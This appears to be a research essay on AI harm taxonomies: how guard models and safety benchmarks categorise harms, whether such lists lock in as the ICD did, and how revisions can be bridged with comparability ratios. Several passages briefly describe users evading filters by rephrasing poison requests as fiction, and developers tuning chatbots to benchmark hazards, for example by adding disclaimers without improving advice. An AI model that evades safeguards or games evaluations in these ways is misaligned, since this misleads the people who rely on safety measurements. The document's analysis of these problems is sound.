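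Roblox trained its own version, Roblox Guard 1.0, on 384,233 examples from three public datasets and from AI-generated data. The company kept each dataset's categories instead of merging them into one list, and treated each category as a separate task. Many examples included an explanation of why the label was correct. The company also varied the order of the explanation, label and category so that the model would not depend on one format.

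SingGuard's developers went further by showing the model the same content under different rules. They narrowed a rule, widened it or added an exemption, then relabelled the content to match. For example, the paracetamol answer for the man with toothache would be unsafe under a rule against any information about overdoses, but safe once the rule exempted normal doses. The developers did this because a model can learn a fixed label for certain content and then fail to apply a new policy.

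These models can follow new rules, but they often make mistakes. On SingGuard's test of changed rules, the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B was right 64.65 per cent of the time and SingGuard 74.15 per cent.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results for a harder test, in which a model had to judge each text correctly under several policies at once. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard did so for 46.3 per cent of the texts, compared with 32.5 per cent for the model OpenAI started from and 43.2 per cent for gpt-5-thinking. These figures look low partly because a text counts as a failure if the model misjudges it under even one policy. A model that judged each of ten policies correctly 93 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right for only 48 per cent of the texts.

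Nandwana and colleagues compared Roblox Guard with fixed-list models. They also trained a version of Roblox Guard without the AI-generated data. Much of that data came from prompts that another model had generated from Roblox's policy. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Test | Roblox Guard | Roblox Guard without AI-generated data | Llama Guard 3 | Best fixed-list model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
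| Roblox's own test | 79.6 | 20.3 | 3.5 | 55.5 (ShieldGemma) |
| OpenAI's 2022 moderation test | 70.3 | 49.2 | 79.4 | 82.1 (ShieldGemma) |
| ToxicChat | 79.1 | 74.8 | 50.9 | 75.7 (BingoGuard) |

Roblox Guard easily won on Roblox's own test, but its training had already covered that list. Without the AI-generated training data it scored 20.3, below several of the fixed-list models. The other two tests are better evidence of how well it adapts. It did best on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, and worse than most of its rivals on OpenAI's test. A company using Roblox Guard with its own list might therefore still need to generate training data for that list.

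On the available evidence, OpenAI's model adapts better. It scored 82.9 on the same 2022 moderation test and between 79 and 80 on ToxicChat, though OpenAI may have set up the tests differently. On RabakBench, the Singaporean test by Chua and colleagues, it did far better than Llama Guard 3 (51.37) and Llama Guard 4 (63.61). Reading the definitions was enough for it to do about as well on that test as Qwen3Guard, a good model with a fixed list.

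OpenAI names two drawbacks. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate, and reasoning through a policy takes too much time and computing power for a platform to check everything this way. To limit this, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its reasoning model examines. Those classifiers could still depend on a fixed list of harms, in which case content involving a new kind of harm might never reach the reasoning model, even if the policy given to that model covers it.

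Speed may be the easier drawback to overcome. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a classifier that checks the actions of AI agents against a policy its users can edit. The classifier takes 58 milliseconds on average and the full system takes 240, while Roblox Guard took about 870 in its developers' test. Jev-Guard judged safety correctly in 93.72 per cent of 7,033 cases, but its developers had already matched the tasks to its policy categories, so the result does not show how well it would work with unfamiliar lists of categories.

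Model weights therefore don't lock in a harm taxonomy for companies that can use a slower model or accept some errors, but could still do so for companies that depend on small, fast classifiers.

### Benchmark scores

A harm taxonomy is harder to change when people use it to compare results over time. SalamahBench's main average gives each of its 11 named categories equal weight, so redrawing a category can change a model's score even if the model's answers stay the same.

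Two of the Arabic-capable models in the study, Fanar 1 and Falcon H1R, each gave unsafe or doubtful answers to 5.6 per cent of the prompts in standard Arabic. But their failure rates averaged across categories were 10.3 per cent for Fanar 1 and 4.5 per cent for Falcon H1R. Most of the gap came from intellectual property, a category with only 166 prompts, where Fanar 1 failed on 54.8 per cent. Merging intellectual property with defamation would lower Fanar 1's average to about 8.2 per cent and leave Falcon H1R's at 4.5 per cent. A reader who did not know about the merger might think Fanar 1 had become safer.

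OpenAI had a similar problem with its own 2022 test. Its rules had changed since people labelled the examples, so it had to adapt one policy before scoring its new models. The models could apply any policy, but the test's correct answers still followed the old policy. OpenAI could use AI to relabel the test, but new scores would not be comparable with the published ones unless someone recalculated those.

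The tools available for scoring can also limit what a benchmark covers. The SalamahBench researchers removed specialised advice from the list because they concluded that current guard models could not reliably check for the disclaimer that MLCommons requires. A chatbot could therefore give dangerous medical advice without affecting its score for any named category. A policy-conditioned classifier might detect a disclaimer, so this obstacle may be temporary.

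However, a benchmark can use different categories from the guard model that scores it. SalamahBench tested three guard models on human-labelled answers. Qwen3Guard, which has its own categories, caught 89 per cent of the unsafe answers. Llama Guard 4 caught 23.4 per cent and PolyGuard 6.7 per cent, although both use categories based on the MLCommons list. SalamahBench therefore kept the MLCommons categories for grouping prompts and used Qwen3Guard to decide which answers were unsafe.

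Benchmarks are still the most likely thing to make the MLCommons list hard to change. SalamahBench cites compatibility as its reason for choosing the list, and every new set of results gives the next team more to compare with. But nobody has yet shown that MLCommons or its users kept a category they thought was bad in order to keep old scores comparable.

### Customers' software

Many guard models return a category along with their verdict, and a company's software may act on that category. If the software shows a helpline when the category is self-harm, and the model's supplier renames or splits that category, the helpline might stop appearing until someone updates the software.

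Filters that return only a verdict avoid this problem. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes software that prompts OpenAI's model to end its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE", then converts the answer to a standard format. A customer's program that reads only this verdict will keep working under any policy. Roblox Guard also returns only whether a text breaks the rules. But SingGuard returns the name of the broken rule, so a program that relies on those names would need an update when the rules change.

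Most such updates should be small, and a supplier could offer the old and new names together for a while. Lock-in through customers' software is unproven and seems unlikely unless many customers have built separate procedures around each category.

### Developers who tune to the test

Hospitals recorded more complications when the codes for them raised payments, and AI developers have a similar reason to concentrate on the harms that a benchmark covers. Preparing a model for one list of harms can greatly raise its score. Adding the AI-generated data raised Roblox Guard's score on the company's own test from 20.3 to 79.6. This made sense for Roblox, which wanted a model that enforced its rules, but a developer could prepare a chatbot for AILuminate's 12 hazards in much the same way.

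Such preparation may not make a chatbot safer in general. In SalamahBench, Alibaba's model Qwen 3.8 gave unsafe or doubtful answers to 3 per cent of the intellectual property prompts in standard Arabic, but to between 17.5 and 33.1 per cent when the researchers put the same prompts into regional dialects. The developers may simply have had little safety data in those dialects, so the gap does not prove that anyone tuned the model to a test. But it shows that a model can do well on one form of a test and badly on another.

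For tuning to cause lock-in, developers would also have to resist changes to the list. They would have a motive, because a new hazard could lower the scores of chatbots tuned to the old ones, and some members of the MLCommons working group work for companies that make chatbots. Even so, the group has already changed its list once. Tuning is likely wherever a score affects sales or reputation, but it has not been shown to cause lock-in.

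### Contracts and rules

Easy relabelling helps least when a list is part of a contract or law. A company in China could use AI to sort its old test questions into better categories, but it would still have to test the 31 official risks until the state changed the national standard. American hospitals were in a similar position when federal rules required them to use ICD-9-CM on their bills.

The Chinese list shows how a rule can take the choice away from companies. It does not yet show lock-in, because officials have been able to revise their requirements since issuing an earlier list in 2024. If a government or a large buyer someday required companies to use the MLCommons list, that list could become hard to change.

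AI has therefore made it much easier for a laboratory to switch taxonomies internally, where it can relabel its data without asking anyone. Changing a shared benchmark, a contract or a law still requires other organisations to agree, and AI does not make them any more willing to do so.

### Does the MLCommons list pass the test?

The MLCommons list at least partly meets the first condition for lock-in, which is having a known defect. SalamahBench reports that it could not measure specialised advice as MLCommons defines it. The large number of prompts in the "Others" category may point to a second defect, but some are there because of how SalamahBench checked the categories.

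Some newcomers choose alternatives. Wróbel and colleagues wrote their own list of five categories for Polish: hate and aggression, vulgar language, sexual content, crime, and self-harm. They left out copyright and disinformation, partly because judging these requires factual knowledge that can go out of date. More than 1,500 volunteers labelled 6,885 texts. On real prompts from Polish users, 77.65 per cent of the texts flagged by their small model were harmful, compared with 31.55 per cent for HerBERT-PL-Guard, which uses Llama Guard's list. The two models learned from different data, so the better result may have little to do with the categories. But the researchers could still compare their model with others while using their own list.

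The third condition, a switching cost that explains why the defect remains, is not met. The SalamahBench team adopted the list for compatibility but removed a category it could not use. Choi and colleagues borrowed from the list without copying it. If the list had locked in, newcomers would probably have felt more pressure to adopt it whole. Version 1.0 is also only about two years old, so no one can have put up with a known defect in it for long.

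The elections category is the closest example of an old choice surviving a revision, but nobody seems to consider it a mistake. The evidence for lock-in would be much stronger if developers agreed that a category was wrong but kept using the old version after MLCommons corrected it, because their earlier scores depended on it.

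## Is disease classification a fair comparison for AI harms?

The ICD is a good guide to what happens when many organisations have to use the same list of AI harms. It is a poorer guide to a company's own rules about what its chatbot may write. Methods for counting deaths only partly apply to AI harms, because no government counts AI harms the way it counts deaths. CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, is a closer match in some ways, since attackers read it and its contributors add to it every day.

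### The argument from analogy

Someone who uses the ICD to predict the future of AI harm taxonomies has to argue roughly as follows:

1. The ICD became hard to change because its users had to match one another's codes, had built records and software around them, and could not safely switch alone.
2. Users of AI harm taxonomies are in the same position, or soon will be.
3. Diseases and AI harms do not differ in any way that would stop these causes from having the same effect.
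4. AI harm taxonomies will therefore become hard to change, and the remedies that helped with the ICD will help with them too.

The claim about the ICD is true mainly of ICD-9-CM, the American billing version. Farr's arrangement by body site probably lasted because it worked well enough. Even in billing, the causes did not always produce lock-in, as Australia's early move to ICD-10 showed. The claim about AI is only partly true so far. Several teams have reused the MLCommons list, but SalamahBench dropped a category it could not use, and nothing prevented it from doing so.

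The conclusion combines a prediction about lock-in with a recommendation for bridge coding, and either could be right without the other. A laboratory that freely changes its categories every year still needs to know how each change affected its counts, so bridge coding could be useful even if no AI taxonomy locks in.

### Nobody registers AI harms

Where death registration is complete, someone must by law report every death, and each person dies once, so the total does not depend on the list of causes. When some deaths were moved out of the influenza and pneumonia category under ICD-10, statisticians could find them under other headings.

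AI harms have no such register and no agreed unit, although some organisations collect reports of incidents. Suppose a man asks a chatbot ten times in one evening how to make a poison. It refuses nine times and answers once, and he loses interest. The company could record ten harmful prompts, one harmful answer, one conversation or one user, while a coroner would record nothing. If he had posted the answer online and three people had died, the company's figures would be the same. A harm that fits none of the company's categories would not appear in its figures.

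The best reply is that people also had to settle what counts as a death. Bowker and Star describe negotiators arguing over whether breathing, attempts at breathing or movement show that a baby is alive, and how long these signs have to last. The answer can determine whether the baby enters the death statistics or counts as stillborn. Countries also took decades to build their death registers. Governments could presumably agree on a unit for AI harms in the same way, but they would still have trouble finding the cases. Deaths are easier to find because there is a body, while someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice at home may never connect the result with the chatbot.

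Hospital statistics are a better comparison for AI harms than death statistics. One patient can have several diagnoses, many ill people never see a doctor, and recorded illness rose when Medicare added lines to its claim form.

Bridge coding still works on a fixed collection, such as AILuminate's 12,000 test prompts or a month of a company's logs. It can show how a new category changes the counts in that collection, but not how much harm is happening outside it. One cause of lock-in is also missing, because no AI laboratory has a long record to protect. The Swiss statisticians stayed out of the international list partly to preserve decades of figures. But a bad category is harder to expose when nobody can compare its totals with actual injuries.

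### People who know the categories

People can adapt their behaviour to a taxonomy of AI harms, whereas a tumour grows the same way whatever code a clerk gives it. Someone who wants a recipe for poison can read a company's rules and rephrase the request as fiction, and a developer who knows AILuminate's 12 hazards can train a chatbot to avoid them.

The ICD also classifies people, and people do react to being classified. In *Kinds of People* (2006), the philosopher Ian Hacking called them "moving targets" because classifying a group changes how its members behave, so they are no longer quite the kind of people researchers described. He named this the looping effect. For example, people diagnosed with depression may act in line with the stereotype of a depressed person, and psychiatrists may then have to revise the diagnosis to fit (Tsou, 2025). Laimann (2020) notes in *Capricious Kinds* that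 people can change so much that the original category becomes obsolete.

According to Epoché Magazine (2018), Hacking held that looping happens only to people, because it requires them to be aware of a label and identify with it, though other philosophers dispute this. An article in *Issues in the Rhetoric of Science* contrasts patients with quarks, which are unaffected by the word physicists use for them. A harm taxonomy can change a chatbot even if the chatbot is unaware of it, because developers read the taxonomy and train the chatbot accordingly.

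So AI harm taxonomies are not unusual in provoking a reaction, but the reaction often runs in the opposite direction. A patient who takes on the traits of a diagnosis makes the category fit better, while a person evading a filter deliberately makes it fit worse. Suppose a filter catches 900 of 1,000 requests for poison recipes in January. By June, half of the people asking have learned to write their requests as fiction, and the filter catches 450 of the 500 plain requests but only 100 of the 500 disguised ones. The number caught has fallen by 39 per cent, although just as many people are asking. Bridge coding would not detect this, because relabelling January's prompts cannot show how people would word them in June.

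Companies that want good grades can also choose between changing how they present their work and changing the work itself, as Bowker and Star's examples from health care illustrate. Psychoanalysts who want insurers to pay describe their work in the biomedical terms of the American psychiatric manual, even though they dislike those terms, but they can leave the treatment unchanged. Nurses may change the care they give. Two nursing researchers wrote in 1985 that nurses "structure their care so that the required forms get filled out". Adapting to a classification is only a problem when the category measures the wrong thing. An AI developer could add a disclaimer to every medical answer, which would satisfy AILuminate's raters without improving the advice, or could make the chatbot refuse to help with poisoning, which is what the test is for.

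The lessons of hospital billing apply well to AI. Upcoding fell after bad publicity and lawsuits, so outside checks probably matter more than careful definitions. How evasion affects lock-in is less clear. It gives whoever maintains a list of harms a reason to revise it often, but developers who have tuned their products to the current version have a reason to object.

### Rules about what to allow

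A clerk who codes a death is trying to record what killed someone, but much of an AI harm taxonomy records what a company has decided to permit. Roblox forbids profanity, while a company that sells writing software to novelists might allow it, and no study could show that either rule is false.

The ICD also contains value judgments, as the disputes over homosexuality and old age showed, and some of its features were chosen for convenience. Bowker and Star write that the original list had about 200 diseases because no more would fit on the large census sheets then in use. What belongs on the list also depends on who will use it. Bowker and Star note that a public health official wants to hear about even one case of plague, while a single case doesn't matter to a statistician.

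This reply shows that disease categories are partly choices, but it does not remove the difference. Countries needed a common answer even to questions of values, because separate answers would have spoiled comparisons between countries. Companies lose nothing by permitting different things, and they need a common description only if they want to compare figures. For example, the amount of paracetamol that damages an adult's liver is a factual matter, and a rater can check whether a chatbot's answer states it. Each company decides whether its chatbot should state it. Two companies could therefore count the same answers in the same category while one blocked them and the other allowed them.

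The ICD's lessons about comparability therefore apply to the descriptions in a harm taxonomy, but hardly at all to the permissions. A company can change a permission on its own, so permissions are unlikely to lock in unless a law or contract fixes them. The test for lock-in still works, but "defect" has to mean that a rule fails to serve its owner's purpose, regardless of what others think of the rule. For example, a rule meant to prevent self-harm is defective if it stops an AI model from telling a man with toothache the normal dose of a painkiller.

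### Months against decades

The last two revisions of the ICD came nearly three decades apart, whereas MLCommons and China each revised their lists within two years. Companies also replace their models often, and they can drop an old category each time. A list that changes this quickly may never build up the installed base that kept ICD-9-CM in use.

Lock-in depends more on how many users have to switch together than on how many years have passed. VHS overtook Betamax within months of going on sale. When a technology changes fast, its taxonomies also develop gaps faster. A list written for chatbots that only answer questions will have gaps once companies let the same models operate a web browser. And WHO was able to add COVID-19 to the ICD quickly because it had left codes empty for new diseases.

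That precaution would suit AI taxonomies well, but the ICD's ten-year interval between revisions would be too long, since much of a list could be out of date before its first revision. More frequent revisions, however, would let small errors in the comparability ratios build up. A ten-year series of deaths usually crosses one revision of the ICD, while a ten-year series of AI harms would cross about ten if the taxonomy were revised yearly.

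### The catalogue of software vulnerabilities

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each publicly known software flaw its own identifier. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs it under a contract with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The founder of the security company Bugcrowd told Lyons, a reporter for The Register, that CVE's entire purpose was to create one reference key for each vulnerability.

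That makes CVE more like a nomenclature than a classification. Each new flaw gets a new number and the old entries stay the same, so the catalogue can grow very fast without disruption. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI. A harm taxonomy could not absorb change as easily, because redrawing one category usually alters the neighbouring ones.

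CVE shows that a public list can function while adversaries read it. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat researchers think attackers may be using AI to analyse patches and published disclosures to quickly attack flaws that already have a fix. Defenders need the same information, because they cannot repair a flaw they have not heard of. The case for publishing detailed harm definitions is somewhat weaker. A CVE entry is useless to attackers once everyone has installed the patch, but there is no comparable fix for the demand for poison recipes.

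An agreed unit also doesn't turn a catalogue into a measure of harm. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that researchers at Cisco Talos found new entries in the CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities had risen 105 per cent in a year. Additions to CISA's list of flaws that attackers had used rose only 37 per cent. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 vulnerabilities, and attackers had exploited one of them. VulnCheck, by contrast, reports that the exploited share has held steady at about 1.4 per cent, which would mean that exploited flaws had doubled too. On either account, most new entries reflect how hard people are searching. A public register of AI failures would probably grow for the same reason.

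The catalogue nearly stopped in April 2025, when MITRE's contract was about to expire without a renewal and MITRE said it would add no new entries after 16 April. *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025) describes what depended on the catalogue, from vendors' tools to incident response.

CISA then extended the contract for 11 months at the last minute. RSIS's *The CVE Funding Crisis* (2025) says the scare exposed the danger of worldwide dependence on a single registry. In response, VulnCheck reserved blocks of identifiers, a new CVE Foundation looked into other ways of governing the programme, and the European Union's cybersecurity agency later launched its own system of identifiers.

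CVE's funding now looks more secure. In January 2026 the CVE Board (2026), a mainly advisory group, heard that funding would not run out in March. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract and that CVE appears to have a protected line in CISA's budget. The contract is still secret, and MITRE has refused to show it even to a Board member who asked repeatedly.

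The quality of CVE entries is a separate problem. CISA published a plan to improve it in September. In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), one specialist said the plan would not fix the most important fault, which is that a growing share of new entries have no machine-readable identifier for the affected software. Another expert said people had been working around poor records for decades.

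CVE therefore has a known defect, and its users have good reason to keep using the same catalogue. But it does not pass the test for lock-in, because nobody has shown that a rival catalogue would have better records. The European agency has its own system but still takes part in CVE, and software can match two identifiers for the same flaw. Two AI harm taxonomies with different category boundaries would be much harder to reconcile.

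## How could an AI harm taxonomy be revised without breaking its record?

An organisation can revise its list of harms and keep its old figures usable if it labels the same set of responses under both the old and new lists and publishes the difference. It also needs codes that keep their meaning, dated versions and a timetable for changes, and the ICD offers a model for each. MLCommons, Meta and OpenAI have all revised a list since the start of 2024 and told users what was new, but none seems to have published a way to convert old counts into new ones.

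### Codes that keep their meaning

ICD-11 gives each disease a permanent identifier, separate from its name and its place in the list. Meta's Llama Guard models had no such identifiers for their categories. When a model finds a text unsafe, it returns a short code for the category. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists 11 codes for Llama Guard 2. For Llama Guard 3, Meta inserted defamation in fifth place, which raised the number in every later category's code by one.

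| Code | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| S5 | Specialised advice | Defamation |
| S6 | Privacy | Specialised advice |
| S10 | Self-harm | Hate |
| S11 | Sexual content | Self-harm |

Suppose a company's software showed a helpline whenever the model returned S10. After the upgrade, until someone noticed the error, the software would have shown the helpline to people who wrote hateful messages instead of people who wrote about self-harm. Meta could have avoided this by adding defamation at the end of the list, where it put elections. Meta kept the new numbering for Llama Guard 4.

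A definition can also change while the category's name stays the same. Vidgen and colleagues put prostitution under sex-related crimes in version 0.5 of the MLCommons list, but Ghosh and colleagues do not include it among their examples for that category in AILuminate 1.0. A company therefore needs to store both the code and the version of the list with every label.

### When stored answers are enough

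*AusClinBench* (2026), a test of language models against Australian clinical policy, had six releases between July and October 2026. The researchers state in the release notes which scores readers can compare. Two releases only added models, so earlier scores stayed valid. Another changed the format of nine questions, and the researchers retested every model on them. In the latest release, they corrected the official answer to a question about acute rheumatic fever. They rescored the stored replies where they could and marked the other results for that question as unmeasured, without rerunning any models.

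*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of tests in which models apply written rules, makes the same distinction. If only the scoring changes, evaluators can score the old responses under both versions, but if the input changes, the models have to answer again. Moving a boundary between two categories in a harm taxonomy therefore takes little work. Adding a new hazard usually takes more, because few of the old prompts will have tested for it.

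The old version should also stay available. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which tests whether software can spot malicious add-ons for AI agents, freezes each published dataset. Corrected labels go into a new release, and old results stay tied to the old release.

### Room for new harms

WHO could give COVID-19 a code quickly because it had left some codes empty. An AI taxonomy can't run out of codes, but reserved ones would still be useful if several companies shared them. The companies could then all count a new harm under the same code while somebody wrote a proper definition.

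Software also has to show whether a score of zero means that a harm was not found or that it was never checked for. When OpenAI added two categories for illicit activity in 2024, a developer reported that OpenAI's Python library returned an empty value for them with the older model. This was correct, because the older model did not check for them. But according to OpenAI's current guide, when the newer model receives an image without text, it returns a score of 0 for hate and the other categories it can detect only in text. A company that included those zeros in its averages would understate hate in images.

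Somebody also has to notice new harms. If a list has a residual category, its steward can read a sample from that category every month and look more closely when the category's share grows. SalamahBench's "Others" category holds 42 per cent of the prompts, which would have exceeded any reasonable threshold for a closer look. AILuminate has no residual category, so its steward would have to read a sample of the answers that passed.

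### When to revise

Redrawing categories on a fixed date each year seems a reasonable start, except for new harms and plain errors, which can't wait. The main reason for a fixed date is to stop a company from redrawing a category just after a bad result. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a small pilot test of how models treat quoted and embedded instructions, follows a similar rule. One of its expected answers proved disputable, but changing it once the responses were known "would create a new claim rather than repair the old one", so the item goes to judges who have not seen the responses.

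The steward should also state beforehand what a revision is meant to improve. If the aim is to clarify a category, *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) suggests checking whether annotators' agreement changes afterwards. If it doesn't, the old definition was probably just as clear, and the revision has disturbed the record for little benefit.

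### Labelling the same responses twice

Suppose a company moves voting advice into its specialised advice category, as MLCommons did. Annotators label 1,000 stored responses under both the old and new category lists. They mark 40 as harmful specialised advice under the old list and 52 under the new one, so the comparability ratio (the new count divided by the old) is 1.30.

The company's published rate for its chatbot then rises from 4.0 per cent under the old list to 5.2 per cent under the new one. Since 4.0 times 1.30 is 5.2, the change of list accounts for the whole rise, and the figures give no reason to think the chatbot has become worse.

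The ratio is only an estimate, because a different 1,000 responses would have given slightly different counts. Its uncertainty depends on how many responses changed label:

*standard error of the ratio's logarithm = √(responses that changed label ÷ (old count × new count))*

If the only changes were 12 additions, the standard error of the log ratio is √(12 ÷ (40 × 52)), or about 0.076. Moving about two standard errors in each direction on the log scale gives a 95 per cent range of 1.12 to 1.51 for the ratio.

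| What changed | Ratio | 95% range | Old rate of 4.0%, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 added, none removed (1,000 responses) | 1.30 | 1.12 to 1.51 | 4.5% to 6.0% |
| 22 added, 10 removed (1,000 responses) | 1.30 | 1.02 to 1.66 | 4.1% to 6.6% |
| 120 added, none removed (10,000 responses) | 1.30 | 1.24 to 1.36 | 5.0% to 5.5% |

So even in the first row, the company can't say that nothing changed. A real fall of 14 per cent or a real rise of 16 per cent would both fit the figures. That assumes the two published rates come from logs large enough to have almost no sampling error. If each came from a separate test of 1,000 responses, a real rise of 50 per cent would fit too. With AI doing most of the labelling, 10,000 responses should be affordable, and most companies would be wise to use at least that many.

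The first two rows have the same ratio, although far more responses changed label in the second. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* proposes a measure called taxonomy drift, which would show this difference. It is the share of fixed prompts and responses whose category changes under a revision that is supposed to keep the same meaning. Drift would be 1.2 per cent in the first row and 3.2 per cent in the second. A company should publish drift beside the ratio.

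The responses also have to be a random sample. *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on a safety system that can follow different policies, audited examples from several benchmarks where the original label contradicted its policy, which it drew from MLCommons and OpenAI. Such an audit is a good way to find out why two lists disagree, but it can't be used to calculate a ratio because it leaves out most of the cases where they agree.

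### Why one ratio may not fit every case

In the example, the 12 added responses were about voting. In a national election year there might be 36, making the new count 76 and the ratio 1.90. A chatbot that refuses all questions about voting would have a ratio of 1.00. Users who write in French and users who write in Hindi mostly vote in different elections, so the ratio could also differ by language in the same month.

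A company should therefore calculate a separate ratio for each of its main models and languages, as far as sample sizes allow. If it still has the responses from an earlier year, it can relabel them instead of using a ratio for that year.

### What MLCommons changed

MLCommons went from 13 hazards in version 0.5 to 12 in AILuminate 1.0 by merging elections into specialised advice. Adding the old counts for the two categories gives only a rough match with the new one, because the criterion also seems to have changed. Llama Guard 3, which Meta built on the earlier MLCommons list, defines the elections category as factually incorrect information about voting. AILuminate 1.0 fails electoral advice that has no disclaimer, whether or not it is true. A correct polling date given with no disclaimer or link to an official source would be acceptable under Llama Guard 3's definition but not under AILuminate's.

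Much of the rest of the test changed at the same time:

| | Version 0.5 | AILuminate 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards tested | 7 | 12 |
| Prompts | 43,090, made from templates and all public | 24,000 from three suppliers, half of them confidential |
| Users imagined | Typical, malicious and vulnerable | Malicious or vulnerable, with or without some knowledge of AI safety |
| Chatbots' own safety filters | Left out | Present in some systems |

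If a chatbot's score had changed between the versions, nobody could have known which of these differences caused the change. Ghosh and colleagues' account of the grading and its limitations includes no method for converting the old scores. The omission mattered little because version 0.5 was only a trial.

MLCommons gave clear instructions about versions. Vidgen and colleagues required anyone who published a result to name the version, and to state that results from deprecated versions are "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision making". Researchers could still publish new results from an old version if they also reported results from the newest one. The pairs of scores for the same chatbot would be a kind of bridge between versions, but they would mix the effect of the new categories with that of the new prompts.

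The list has been stable since then. Version 1.1 added French in February 2025 and kept the twelve categories, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). MLCommons also kept them for a draft benchmark of jailbreaks, prompts written to bypass a chatbot's safeguards. The benchmark measures how much worse a chatbot does under attack than in the ordinary test, and this comparison only works if both tests use the same list.

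AILuminate's grades can change even when the list stays the same. All but the top grade depend on how a chatbot compares with a reference, the weaker of the two best-scoring small open models. Suppose a chatbot gives unacceptable answers to 2 per cent of the prompts. If the reference also scores 2 per cent, the chatbot's grade is "Good". If better open models later bring the reference down to 0.6 per cent, the unchanged chatbot's grade falls to "Poor". The percentages are therefore better than the grades for following a trend.

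### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's first moderation service covered sexual, hateful and violent content and the promotion of self-harm, according to OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling*. By 2024 it also had categories for harassment. That September, OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced a new model that added two categories, one for advice on wrongdoing in general and one for advice on violent wrongdoing.

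These additions did not have to reduce any other count, because the service scores each category separately and one text can fall into several. But a request for shoplifting tips that fitted no earlier category could now be flagged, so a customer's total of flagged texts could rise even if what people wrote had not changed.

The new model also scored the old categories differently. One developer ran the same text through both models and posted the scores under OpenAI's developer forum notice, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*. The score for harassment rose from 0.46 to 0.89, while the score for graphic violence fell from 0.46 to 0.18. A customer who counted any score above 0.5 would have recorded the text as harassment under the new model but not the old one. One text proves little about the average change in scores, but it shows that customers with their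 own cut-offs needed to check them.

OpenAI told developers that the update was backwards compatible, and that cut-offs set on the new model should work much the same on later ones. But its current guide says that policies relying on the scores may need recalibration. The 2024 announcement compares the two models' accuracy in 40 languages, but doesn't report how many texts each would put in each category. Customers could work this out themselves, since the old model was still available when the new one came out.

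The 13 categories have not changed since. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists them for the same model, whose name includes its release date. A customer who records that name with each result can at least tell which model produced it.

### Private logs, leaked prompts and new labellers

The most realistic responses for double labelling come from conversations with real users, but keeping these for years creates a privacy risk. Ghosh and colleagues considered it almost impossible to use recorded prompts from real users, partly for this reason, and MLCommons hired companies to write prompts instead. A company can avoid long storage by applying both lists to new responses for a month and keeping only three totals: the number of responses marked under the old list, under the new list, and under both. However, it then can't relabel those responses at the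 next revision.

Stored test prompts avoid the privacy problem but can leak into training data. Later models may then look safer than they are because they have learned the right answers to those prompts, though a ratio calculated from answers given before the leak is still valid. To reduce this risk, MLCommons keeps its official prompts secret and holds others in reserve. Replacing prompts also changes the test, so the old and new prompts need to overlap for a while.

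The AI models that do the labelling also change, and this may be the hardest part to control. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, three locally run models judged the same 54 responses, 7 of which the author considered rule violations. When the models could see the expected behaviour, one found 3 of the 7 and another found 6. A company that replaced the first model with the second could have seen its count double without changing its list of harms. The sample is tiny, and stronger models would probably agree more often.

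The remedy is to change the list and the labeller one at a time. Suppose the old labeller marks 40 responses under the old list and 52 under the new one, and a new labeller then marks 58 under the new list. Changing the list raises the count by a factor of 1.30, and changing the labeller raises it by a further factor of 1.12. If the company had changed both at once, it would have seen only the combined factor of 1.45.

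Medical laboratories once had a similar problem with cholesterol tests. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) describes how a CDC programme made results comparable across more than 500 laboratories by giving them a common reference method. For harm labels, the equivalent would be a fixed set of responses, carefully labelled by humans, that every new labeller has to classify before a company uses that labeller.

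### Revisions that hide a trend

Frequent revision can make a worsening chatbot look stable, even if every change is reasonable. Suppose harmful advice becomes 10 per cent more common each year, while each yearly revision narrows the category enough to remove 10 per cent of the count. After five years, the published rate would have fallen from 4.0 to 3.8 per cent, although under the original category it would have risen to 6.4 per cent.

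An outsider could work this out from published ratios by dividing the latest rate by all five, though the errors in the ratios would build up. A simpler safeguard is to keep applying the original list to a sample of responses every year. A policy-conditioned classifier can do this with little extra work, because it only needs the old definitions. The original list will miss newer harms, but it gives a second series unaffected by revisions, as long as the company checks each new labeller against the old one.

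## Could AI laboratories share one taxonomy, and who would maintain it?

AI laboratories could probably share a small core of categories for describing harms, as long as each stays free to add its own and to decide what its products refuse. Competition law makes it risky for rival companies to agree on what their chatbots will refuse. No existing organisation is well placed to maintain even the shared core by itself. MLCommons has the most suitable list but cannot require laboratories to use it. The European Union and the United States have more power, but their rules for the most capable models mostly concern catastrophic risks and accidents.

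### Three designs, one category

Suppose three companies have chatbots that behave identically. In every 100,000 answers, each chatbot demeans people for their race or religion 30 times, for their sexuality 12 times and for their occupation 8 times. Company A counts remarks about race, religion and sexuality as hate, and reports 42 cases. Company B puts remarks about sexuality under insults, as the Singaporean test RabakBench does, and reports 30 cases of hate. Company C counts remarks about race, religion and occupation as hate, and reports 38.

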